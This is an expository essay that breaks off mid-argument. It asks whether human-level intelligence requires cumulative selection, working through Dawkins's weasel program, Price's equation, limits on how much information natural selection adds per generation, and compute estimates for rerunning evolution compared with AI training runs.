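# Does human-level intelligence require cumulative selection, and can markets or web content supply it?

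## Cumulative selection and what the question asks

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more common in a population because individuals with the trait leave more offspring. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 to explain how living things come to look designed when nobody designed them, and biologists use it to explain the human brain as well as the eye and the wing. Selection in nature is cumulative, meaning that it continues over many generations and each round starts from what earlier rounds kept.

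If cumulative selection produced the only human-level intelligence we know of, perhaps any such intelligence requires it. And if selection can produce intelligence in animals, other processes in which things compete and multiply might produce it too. In markets, firms grow, imitate one another and go bankrupt. On the web, some videos, jokes and pages spread while others go unnoticed. Whether any of this is the same kind of selection, and of comparable strength, depends on what cumulative selection is and how to measure it.

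### Sorting once and sorting many times

Waves on a beach sort pebbles by size without anyone arranging them. Richard Dawkins begins with sieves of this kind in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) because they create order, though very little. The sorting happens once, and nothing then copies the result and improves it further. This is single-round selection (Dawkins writes "single-step"), and it cannot account for something like haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood. One of its four chains alone is a string of 146 amino acids drawn from 20 kinds, which allows about 10^190 arrangements, far too many for one round of sorting to find the right one.

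To show what repeated selection adds, Dawkins wrote a small program to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each drawn from 27 symbols (26 letters and a space). A program that types a new random string at each attempt therefore has one chance in 27^28, or about 10^40, of getting it right. Dawkins's program instead starts from one random string and makes many copies, with a small chance of error in the copying. It keeps the copy closest to the target, however slight the resemblance, and copies that one in turn. In three runs it reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in a slow programming language, and a faster language cut the time to 11 seconds. Dawkins estimated that the same computer, typing new random strings at the same rate, would have needed about 10^30 years.

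Cumulative selection is faster because it keeps partial successes. The probabilities multiply when all 28 characters must come right at once, but if the process can keep each correct character while it works on the others, the waiting times add up to an average of 756 tries, or 27 for each of 28 positions. This figure is idealised, since the program sometimes loses a correct letter to a copying error. The task can also be measured in bits of selection, where one bit is the information gained by halving the remaining possibilities. Singling out one string among 27^28 takes about 133 bits, and a single round that keeps one candidate in a thousand supplies about ten.

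Dawkins warns that the weasel program is misleading. The main difference from evolution is that its target exists before the search begins. The programmer typed in the finished phrase, so all 133 bits were in the machine from the start and selection only moved them from one place to another. Evolution has no target phrase. It always selects for short-term survival or reproduction, so each intermediate stage of an organ has to be of some use to the animal that carries it. Intermediate strings in the weasel program don't have to be useful. The best string of generation 30 in the first run, METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, scores well even though it is meaningless. Dawkins's next program has no target. Nine numerical "genes" steer a rule for drawing branched figures, and a person looks over each brood and picks the one to breed from. This replaces the stored answer with a human chooser, who is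 in the same position as a customer in a market or a reader on the web.

Cumulative selection also needs conditions that clouds don't meet. Clouds break up into daughter clouds, and now and then one looks like a weasel, but no lineage of weasel-shaped clouds develops. Dawkins points out that this would require a daughter cloud to resemble its own parent more than it resembles clouds in general, and its chance of leaving daughters to depend on its shape.

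Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, makes the same point with stars in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. A star that explodes soon after forming is less likely to be in the sky when someone looks up, so the visible stars are a selected set, biased towards the long-lived. But if some accident lets one star burn longer than its neighbours, no later star burns longer as a result, because nothing copies the feature. Nobody expects astronomers to find intricate machinery inside stars that makes them last. One reader of the essay objected that later stars do form from the debris of earlier ones and contain more heavy elements. They do, but the debris mixes, so, as with the cloud, no star inherits whatever made a particular predecessor last.

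### Price's equation

Everything so far has been a matter of yes or no: either the results feed into another round or they do not. To compare a market with a gene pool one needs amounts. The usual tool is an equation that George Price, an American chemist and journalist turned evolutionary theorist, derived around 1970. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it, it reads:

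Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring. Fitness, w, is a parent's number of offspring divided by the population average, so w averages 1. Δz is the amount by which a parent's offspring differ from that parent. The first term, the covariance of fitness with the trait, is the part of the change due to selection. The second is the part due to imperfect transmission, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. The offspring average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parental average E(z) leaves the covariance plus the transmission term, because E(w) = 1.

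Suppose half of a population has a trait whose bearers leave 3% more offspring than non-bearers. The trait value z is 1 for bearers and 0 for non-bearers, so its average is the trait's share of the population, 0.5. The average individual leaves 1.015 times as many offspring as a non-bearer, so bearers have a relative fitness w of 1.03/1.015, or 1.0148. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, which is 0.5 × 1.0148 − 0.5 = 0.0074. If copying is perfect, the second term is zero, and the trait goes from 50% of the population to 50.74% in one generation.

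Even this small advantage compounds. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by 3% each generation, and after a hundred generations bearers make up about 95% of the population. A new mutation takes longer to spread because it starts with a single bearer. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the average number of generations a successful mutation needs to take over a population of size N as 2 ln(N)/s, where s is the advantage. For s = 3% and a population of 100,000, that comes to 768 generations. Most new mutations with this advantage never spread, since the chance that a single one does is only about twice its advantage, or 6%.

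If 2% of the bearers' offspring now fail to inherit the trait, the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.0148 × (−0.02) = −0.0101, which outweighs the 0.0074 from selection. The trait's share falls to 49.7% in the first generation and eventually to about 31%, even though its bearers are as fertile as before. If the loss rate rises above about 2.9% per generation, the trait disappears. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, says that selective improvement and decay in transmission often push a trait in opposite directions.

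Some critics call the equation vacuous because it follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing but argues that it is useful for defining selection in any population, biological or not, and for separating selection from every other cause of change. That separation matters outside biology. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot details in the same way. The songs grew simpler in all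 three versions, along nearly identical curves. Selection explains the result only in the first. The second had no selection, and in the third selection favored complicated songs but the effect of forgetting was stronger.

With genes, one can usually infer selection from the outcome, because DNA copying is so accurate, and its errors depend so little on what the DNA encodes, that the transmission term is close to zero. Human learners change what they pass on, often in a consistent direction and often on purpose. So if firms become better run over the decades, or web pages become easier to read, that alone does not show that selection caused the improvement.

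### How copying errors erase gains

The 2% loss example concerned a trait that an individual either has or lacks. Many traits vary by degree, and for these, copying fidelity means how closely a copy resembles its source and for how many generations the resemblance lasts. If each copy keeps half of its source's difference from the baseline, a parent 10 points above the baseline has offspring 5 points above it, and the next three generations are 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 points above it. About 6% of the original difference remains after four generations. If each copy kept 99% of the difference, about 96% would remain.

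The effect on accumulation is larger than those two figures suggest. Suppose selection adds one unit of improvement in every generation, and copying then keeps a fixed fraction of the total. If copying keeps 50%, the total levels off at one unit, because each round of copying then destroys as much as selection added. If it keeps 99%, the total levels off at 99 units. Yudkowsky argues that if great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble their great-great-grandparents, a lineage never accumulates more than about four generations' worth of selection.

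Accumulation is limited by loss in the thing being copied, not by how closely offspring resemble their parents. Children resemble their parents only partly in height or temperament, yet breeders and natural selection both make lasting progress on such traits. Much of the mismatch comes from the environment and from the shuffling of genes between two parents, while the genes themselves pass on almost unaltered. Yudkowsky gives the error rate of DNA as about 10^-8 per base per generation. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 bases has a more than 99% chance of being copied unchanged through the 768 generations of the earlier example. That is ample time for it to spread through the population and for a second gene that depends on it to start spreading.

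### The conditions for complex adaptations

It takes little for some selection to occur. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, sets out the common view that variation, selection and heredity together form a general procedure, one that produces evolution in any material where information gets copied. Yudkowsky was answering a still broader statement by Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely because limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to create selection pressure, meaning that differences in a trait affect how many copies its bearers leave. Yudkowsky's reply is to ask how much pressure. A trickle of selection may shift an average here and there without ever building an eye. For selection to build complex adaptations, the essay asks for all of the following:

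- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their traits
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the traits and reproduction
- inheritance of the traits with high fidelity over long lines of descent
- frequent births, so that newcomers regularly make up a large part of the breeding population
- many iterations through which all of this stays true

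Most of the list follows from Price's equation. Its covariance term is large only if traits vary, reproduction varies and the two are correlated. High-fidelity inheritance keeps the transmission term small. Births and iterations determine how many times the equation applies.

Yudkowsky illustrates several of the conditions with hypothetical self-copying molecular machines. Suppose one machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a slightly better variant every 999.99999 seconds. Even if design correlates perfectly with reproduction, reproduction varies so little that the covariance is minute and almost nothing changes. Or suppose the machines consume the whole Earth and then stop because they have run out of material. Resources are then as limited as they could be, but without deaths to make room for new copies, the population might not get through one more generation before the Sun dies.

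The list has two weaknesses as a test. Its key words ("substantial", "frequent", "high") are not quantified. It also gives sufficient conditions, so missing one does not prove a process incapable. The case against a process depends on the arithmetic of the two terms, which has to be done separately for each process. Yudkowsky does a rough version of this calculation for corporations and concludes that selection contributes only a handful of bits to their design. Selection can also matter without building anything. A reader of the essay imagined a population of copying machines, each with a cut-out that stops it after a while, and one mutant whose cut-out fails. One round of selection is enough for the mutant to overrun the rest, even though its only new feature is a broken part.

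### Three claims

Asking whether human-level intelligence requires cumulative selection, and whether markets or web content can supply it, brings together three claims that stand or fall separately:

1. Intelligence cannot arise without cumulative selection.
2. Firms undergo enough cumulative selection to produce it.
3. Web content undergoes enough cumulative selection to produce it.

Someone who accepts the claim about necessity but rejects the other two could conclude that neither markets nor the web will ever produce a mind. It is also possible to reject all three claims and still expect machine intelligence soon by other means.

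"Enough" also requires both quantity, the subject of most of the arithmetic above, and direction. Price's equation applies to one trait at a time, and selection increases whichever traits go with leaving more copies. If a video spreads because its first two seconds hold viewers' attention, then any amount of selection on videos will yield better first seconds. Selection will yield intelligence only if the more intelligent variants leave more copies.

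The word "arise" also has two senses. In biology it means to come about without a designer, and Darwin's theory is fascinating because it shows how a process without foresight can produce things that look planned. An AI system comes about when engineers build it. They have goals, can discard a bad idea before trying it, and train their models by methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter of a model in the direction that reduces its error. So cumulative selection may well be necessary for intelligence to arise undesigned, even if it is not necessary for engineers to build it. A defender of necessity can reply that the builders' own minds came from natural selection, so every artificial mind has natural selection in its ancestry. That is correct, but it makes the claim much weaker, because it no longer implies that making an AI system must itself involve a population of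 copies, births and deaths.

Many processes fall between undesigned and designed. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on natural selection and advanced AI, adopts the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. It holds that a process is less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct more of it. Its model for AI development is animal domestication, in which people breed for traits they want. Blackmore is more permissive and does not require variation to be blind in every evolving system. The disagreement is partly about terminology. For markets and the web, the useful question is how much of the design in a successful firm or page came from repeated copying and sorting, and how much from the people who thought it up.

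### What counts as human-level

Human-level intelligence is the ability to match or exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, regardless of how a system achieves it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes this from human-like intelligence, which means thinking by processes comparable to those of people, and notes that a system can have either one without the other. The distinction matters here because evolution shaped human thought processes. A definition that required similar processes would nearly decide in advance that cumulative selection is necessary, since a system that arose differently would probably not qualify, however well it performed.

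Two recent papers make the standard more exact. In *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and vision, drawn from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. They distinguish this from matching the combined expertise of a whole economy, which is far harder. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also use ten faculties. They propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and they judge what the system accomplishes, regardless of how.

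*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects this approach entirely. It argues that people differ too much in ability, schooling and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed point of comparison. It also argues that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison, while a theory would need a formal property. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a theorem about generality, but it matters less for a question about origins. For that question, a stated sample of adults is a workable standard, and human minds differ so much from stars or clouds that the choice of sample hardly matters.

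The choice of standard matters more for current AI, since it decides whether intelligence without a long history of selection is still hypothetical. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. By contrast, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue in a *Nature* comment, which Erika Johnson describes for the university, that large language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. They point out that nobody asks a person to be free of error or to master every field, and that a mind need not be built like a brain. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*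 (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

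## How much selection went into the human mind

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature had been one random attempt at a design, even 10^40 attempts would have been only just enough to find something as improbable as the 28-character line in Dawkins's program. Counting creatures therefore measures very little of what selection did, because it leaves out the accumulation of improvements over generations.

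Two other measures are more useful. Bits measure how much information selection has put into the genome. Computation measures how much work a computer would have to do to repeat the process, including simulating the brains. The information would make a small computer file, but the computation would be far larger than any that people have run.

### How one gene spreads

Even a helpful mutation usually disappears within a few generations, because its first few bearers happen to die young or leave no offspring. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses in its general form, gives the chance that a mutation spreads to everyone. For one new copy in a population of N individuals, each with a single copy of the gene, it becomes

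P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where s is the advantage. With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the denominator is practically 1 and the numerator is 0.058, which is the 6% chance of the earlier example. For small advantages the numerator is close to 2s, and N drops out. The mutation is most at risk while it has a handful of bearers, and at that stage the number of non-bearers makes no difference.

In a population of N, a mutation with no advantage has a 1 in N chance of spreading to every member by luck. An advantage much smaller than 1/N barely raises that chance. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of 0.001% raises it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000.

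The chance that a beneficial mutation spreads also depends on how unevenly individuals reproduce. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* that, for a broad class of large populations, this chance is about 2s/ρ², where s is the mutation's reproductive advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. The simple rule of 2s assumes a variance of 1. If the variance is 4, because a few individuals have most of the offspring, a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 1.5% chance of spreading.

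The time to spread is about ln(N²)/s, or 2 ln(N)/s, generations because the ratio of bearers to non-bearers has to climb from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N², and it grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Population size has little effect because only its logarithm enters the formula. For a 3% advantage, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives 875 generations in a population of 500,000 and 768 in one of 100,000. The size of the advantage matters much more. A 1% advantage in a population of a million, the essay's figure for humanity in hunter-gatherer times, takes 2,763 generations to spread, or about 55,000 years at 20 years per generation.

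The right mutation also has to occur. With one copying error per 10^8 bases, a particular base changes about once in a hundred generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, one that spreads takes about 1,700 generations on average to appear, which is longer than the 920 or so it then takes to spread. Some genes also depend on others. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on both is unlikely to spread until B is common too.

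These times add up only for genes that depend on one another. Independent genes can spread at the same time if recombination, the shuffling of the parents' genes in sexual reproduction, brings them together. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* models two helpful mutations that arise on different chromosomes, so recombination has to produce a chromosome that carries both. How much selection can achieve in a generation therefore depends on how many genes it can act on at once, and theorists have disagreed about this by a factor of about 10,000.

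### Bits per generation

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a low limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has n offspring and the population stays the same size, on average two of the n breed. Selecting two out of n supplies log2(n/2) bits, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. Chance deaths make the real figure lower.

Worden counts only information that shows in the body or in behaviour. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds one bit. The limit applies to all of a species' traits together, including the immune system, the limbs and the brain. Worden expects the brain's share to be less than 1 bit per generation.

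In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result with a simple model. A genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. Among random genomes, the number of good sites has a standard deviation of √G/2, so removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Without recombination, selection soon uses up this variation, after which gains depend on new mutations and fall to about 1 bit per generation. Recombination reshuffles the survivors' sites and restores most of the variation, so the next round gains about as much as the last. For a genome of 10^8 bits, √G is 10,000.

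Worden mainly objects that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A cell extracts energy from food through a cycle of chemical reactions. Each reaction needs its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails the others are useless, so the enzymes' contributions to fitness at least multiply. The same is true of a brain in which cells of one type have to connect to cells of another. Worden also objects that MacKay counts good sites in the genome without saying what they do for the animal.

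However, MacKay's result still holds when good sites multiply fitness instead of adding to it. If each good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, individuals rank in the same order as when each adds the same amount, so the same half dies. The harder cases are those in which a part is useless until other parts are in place. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. No individual has all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, perhaps ten of 4 bits, each worth 2%. One individual in 16 has the right 4 bits at random, and their share takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But this assumes that the stages happen one after another. Independent stages can overlap, and recombination helps when they do.

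A more general result shows why the two sides got such different answers. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, imagine the same population evolving many times over, with selection and without it. They define the information D as the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

D = Σ ψ log2(ψ/φ)

Here ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ its probability without. If selection reliably sets n bases that would otherwise be random, D is 2n bits. They then prove that the gain in one generation obeys

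ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. ⟨C⟩ is the expected cost of selection, a measure of how unequally the genotypes reproduce. For a given population, C = Σ x w log2 w, where x is the share of each genotype and w its relative fitness. It is zero if all genotypes have the same expected number of offspring. The proof uses standard models in which the population size is constant and fitter individuals are proportionally more likely to become parents. It does not require fitness to be additive.

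This limit is about N times as high as the early ones, but a population can approach it only when selection on each site is weak. At the opposite extreme, only the bearers of one new mutation reproduce. The mutation takes over in one generation, which yields log2(N) bits, or about 17 in a population of 100,000. The cost C is also log2(N), so the population gains one bit per unit of C. The early limits describe this case. Weak selection changes the odds at each site only slightly, as in the example of 1.1 in 10,000, but it adds so little to C that it can act on thousands of sites at once.

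Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection biased each site by less than a tenth of a bit, but together the sites held 88 bits of information about the trait, and this took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. The result partly answers Worden, since fitness was multiplicative and the information was in the trait itself. However, the simulation had no parts that are useless without others. The more an organ consists of such parts, the closer its evolution probably comes to Worden's pace.

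For a population of 10,000 with two selected parents and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution kept up this rate for long, because some selection was strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

### How much the genome can hold

Copying errors also limit how much information selection can maintain in a genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate this limit for mammals. A mutation that kills one bearer in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 bearers before it causes a death, so mild and severe mutations each cause about one death. If selection supplies about 1 bit per generation and copying makes one error per 10^8 bases, selection can protect about 10^8 bases. At 2 bits per base, this is 25 megabytes, or about 3% of the human genome's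 3 billion bases.

Yudkowsky then wrote a short simulation to check the result, and the simulation contradicted it. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a reader of the essay, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, this is because one death can remove many harmful mutations at once, since the individuals who die carry more than average. If genomes contain M harmful mutations on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M, so a round of selection removes something like √M mutations per genome. At mammalian error rates, the limit would then be around 10^16 bases, millions of times the size of the genome.

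That simulation is idealised too, because it always eliminates the least fit. But because of it, Yudkowsky advised readers not to cite the 25-megabyte figure. He kept the view, which he credits to the biologist George Williams, that most selection maintains existing information and that mammals are no more complex than dinosaurs were. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a different objection in the comments, that even if selection chooses only a few bits, those bits interact with many random ones, and nearly all of them can end up having a function.

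The formulas of Hledík and colleagues fit this history. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about ln(2)/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the error rate. For mammals that is about 70 million bits, close to Yudkowsky's answer. Under weak selection with recombination, the figure is higher by a factor of roughly the population size, so the size of the genome becomes the limit. Its 3 billion bases can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Less than 15% of the bases show detectable selection. At the full 2 bits per base, those would hold about 110 megabytes, plus whatever the weakly selected sites contain.

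### Since the split from chimpanzees

LessWrong's summary dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to five million years ago, or 250,000 generations of 20 years each. The three rates give very different totals for that period.

| Rate | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, rough figure | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, example for 10,000 individuals | 600 | 19 megabytes |
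| MacKay's model with a genome of 10^8 bits | 10,000 | 310 megabytes |

The last total is impossible because a genome of 10^8 bits holds only 12.5 megabytes. In MacKay's model, selection would set nearly every site within tens of thousands of generations, so the speed limit would hardly matter over a period this long.

Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA provides a check that doesn't depend on any of these theories. The two species share about 95% of their sequence. The remaining 5% is 150 million bases, or about 37 megabytes, and roughly half of it changed on the human side. Most of those changes are probably neutral and spread by chance, so the information that selection added since the split, for all traits together, is probably well below 19 megabytes. The lowest estimate, 31 kilobytes, is still equivalent to about 31,000 characters of plain text, and if Aaronson is right, a small number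 of selected changes can have large effects.

Worden applies the low limit to the brain. Animals with brains go back more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design contains at most 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The human brain's rapid growth took about two million years, less than 1% of the time since brains first appeared, and Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new. People would then differ from other primates mainly in having more neural circuits, with few new kinds.

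These numbers are only as reliable as the limit they are based on, but an older genetic finding is consistent with them. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* reports that the protein sequences of brain-expressed genes had changed quickly in mice and slowly in humans. Wu, one of the researchers, suggested that many brain proteins work together, so most changes to one of them do harm. Wu suspected that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in how much protein the genes make.

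Worden also uses the limit to reject the theory that language began with a single sudden change, less than 200,000 years ago, that allowed people to nest phrases inside one another. Worden argues that if the change needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that anyone in a population of about 8,000 had it was one in 2,000. But that is the chance for one generation, and 200,000 years contain 10,000 generations, so the change would probably have appeared several times. The fixation formulas give the chance that it would then have spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* works with those formulas and finds no support in them for the single-mutation theory.

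### The genomic bottleneck

However fast selection acted, everything it gave the brain had to pass through the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, and identifying one of them takes about 37 bits. At 1,000 connections per neuron, which is a low figure, a complete list would take nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

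The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019. The genome has to contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and growth and experience supply the detail. On this view, evolution mostly produced a learner, and most of what an adult knows is not in the genes. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he defended the 25-megabyte figure, writing that the brain's core learning algorithms would have to fit within it. That figure no longer stands, but the same reasoning works with 750 megabytes.

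Newborn brains can have built-in structure despite the bottleneck, because a short rule can produce a large, regular pattern, just as one instruction can tile a floor. Many animals walk or hunt soon after birth with little practice. Zador stresses how much animal behaviour is innate, and regards learning in animals as building on this inherited structure. The argument therefore rules out a plan that specifies every connection, but it does not settle how much of human ability comes from the rules and how much from learning.

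### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The human genome is small, but the evolutionary process that produced it involved an enormous number of brains. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to repeat that process in one year. They argue that finding out which of two variants is more intelligent requires letting both develop, learn and act, so most of the computation would go to simulating neurons. They assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time.

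Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a simple model and about 10^10 with the most detailed models. Models that treat groups of neurons as one unit might need as few as one operation per neuron for each simulated second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the required computing speed by 10^9.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end follows from their inputs, since 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 is 10^44. The lower end should be 10^25 × 1 × 10^9, or 10^34. A lower end of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, which is less than any model they list needs. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary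 computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, the gap to 10^34 would take about 120 years to close.

A second estimate became influential in debates about when human-level AI would arrive. According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for a report on this question. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with six biological quantities, which the research group Epoch AI describes. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's assumptions that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed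 about 10^25 operations per second, or 10^41 operations over a billion years, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds.

Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's rates for a one-year run by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives totals that can be compared with actual AI training. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations in total.

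| | Total operations | Operations per second, if spread over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10^41 | 10^34 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^19 |

The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 20 years, or a year or two less if other 2026 runs were several times larger than Grok 4, as they may have been. Cotra's figure is close to the recalculated low end partly by coincidence, since hers counts worms and the low end counts insects. Shulman and Bostrom's more detailed neuron models would also raise their total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

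### Why the totals may overstate the need

Both estimates include animals that contributed little to the human mind. Yudkowsky points out that evolutionary lineages don't share discoveries, so foxes and lions gain nothing when snakes evolve a better venom. Insects are not our ancestors, so selection on their brains affected ours only through the environment in which our ancestors lived. Counting only the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees gives a much lower total. If 10 million people had been alive throughout, with brains that perform 10^15 operations per second, as Cotra's report assumes for people today, the total over five million years would be about 10^36 operations. The real total was lower because there were fewer people and earlier brains were smaller. But a rerun of this period would have to start with an ape's brain, which would have to be built first.

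Most selection, even among our own ancestors, was for something other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention immune systems and parasites evolving in response to each other, and the evolution of the molecules that supply cells with energy. A computer doesn't need those molecules because it can draw power from the electricity grid. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In a dangerous environment, where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning, and selection may favour a smaller brain.

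An engineer could also run the search less wastefully. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that is better than any similar one but far from the best. An engineer could notice this and change the conditions, or make the tests gradually harder. A test of reasoning also wouldn't have to last a lifetime.

Comparing the operations brains perform with the bits selection adds to the gene pool shows how much room for improvement there may be. With the same 10 million people and 20-year generations, the brains of one generation perform about 6 × 10^30 operations, more than 10,000 times the total for Grok 4. That generation adds 1 bit to the gene pool by Worden's rough figure, and at most 600 bits in the example of Hledík and colleagues. Almost nothing those brains learn enters the genes, although culture passes some of it on and accumulates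 far faster than genetic information.

The estimates may also be too low, because they cover only nervous systems. Sempere is concerned that Cotra's figure leaves out the environment, which a simulation would also need. If the environment had to be physically accurate down to small details, simulating it could take far more computation than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature and take less computation. They also warn that the amount of evolution that happened on Earth may not be enough to produce intelligence on a typical planet, since only planets where intelligence did evolve have anyone to do the calculation.

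Shulman and Bostrom cannot quantify the possible savings, which they write could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of 15 orders of magnitude would bring the evolution anchor below the computation used for Grok 4, while savings of 5 would leave it billions of times larger.

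## Arguments that intelligence needs cumulative selection

Estimates of how much selection produced the human mind leave open whether a mind could come about without any. The best-known case that it could not comes from Richard Dawkins, who makes it for living things in general. Applied to intelligence, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is organised complexity, which is too improbable to arise by chance.
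2. Cumulative selection is the only known undirected process that builds organised complexity.
3. Therefore an intelligence that nobody designed must have come from cumulative selection.

### Why chance is not enough

A complex thing has some quality that one can specify in advance and that a random arrangement of its parts would almost never have. For a swallow the quality is flight. For organisms in general it is the ability to stay alive and reproduce, which many arrangements of parts would have but vastly more would lack. Improbability alone doesn't make a thing complex. The rocks of Mont Blanc could have ended up in billions of other arrangements, yet nobody thinks the actual one needs a special explanation. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins explains the difference with a bicycle lock that has 4,096 positions. Each is equally unlikely to come up, but only 1207 opens the lock, and the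 manufacturer fixed that number before anyone spun the wheels.

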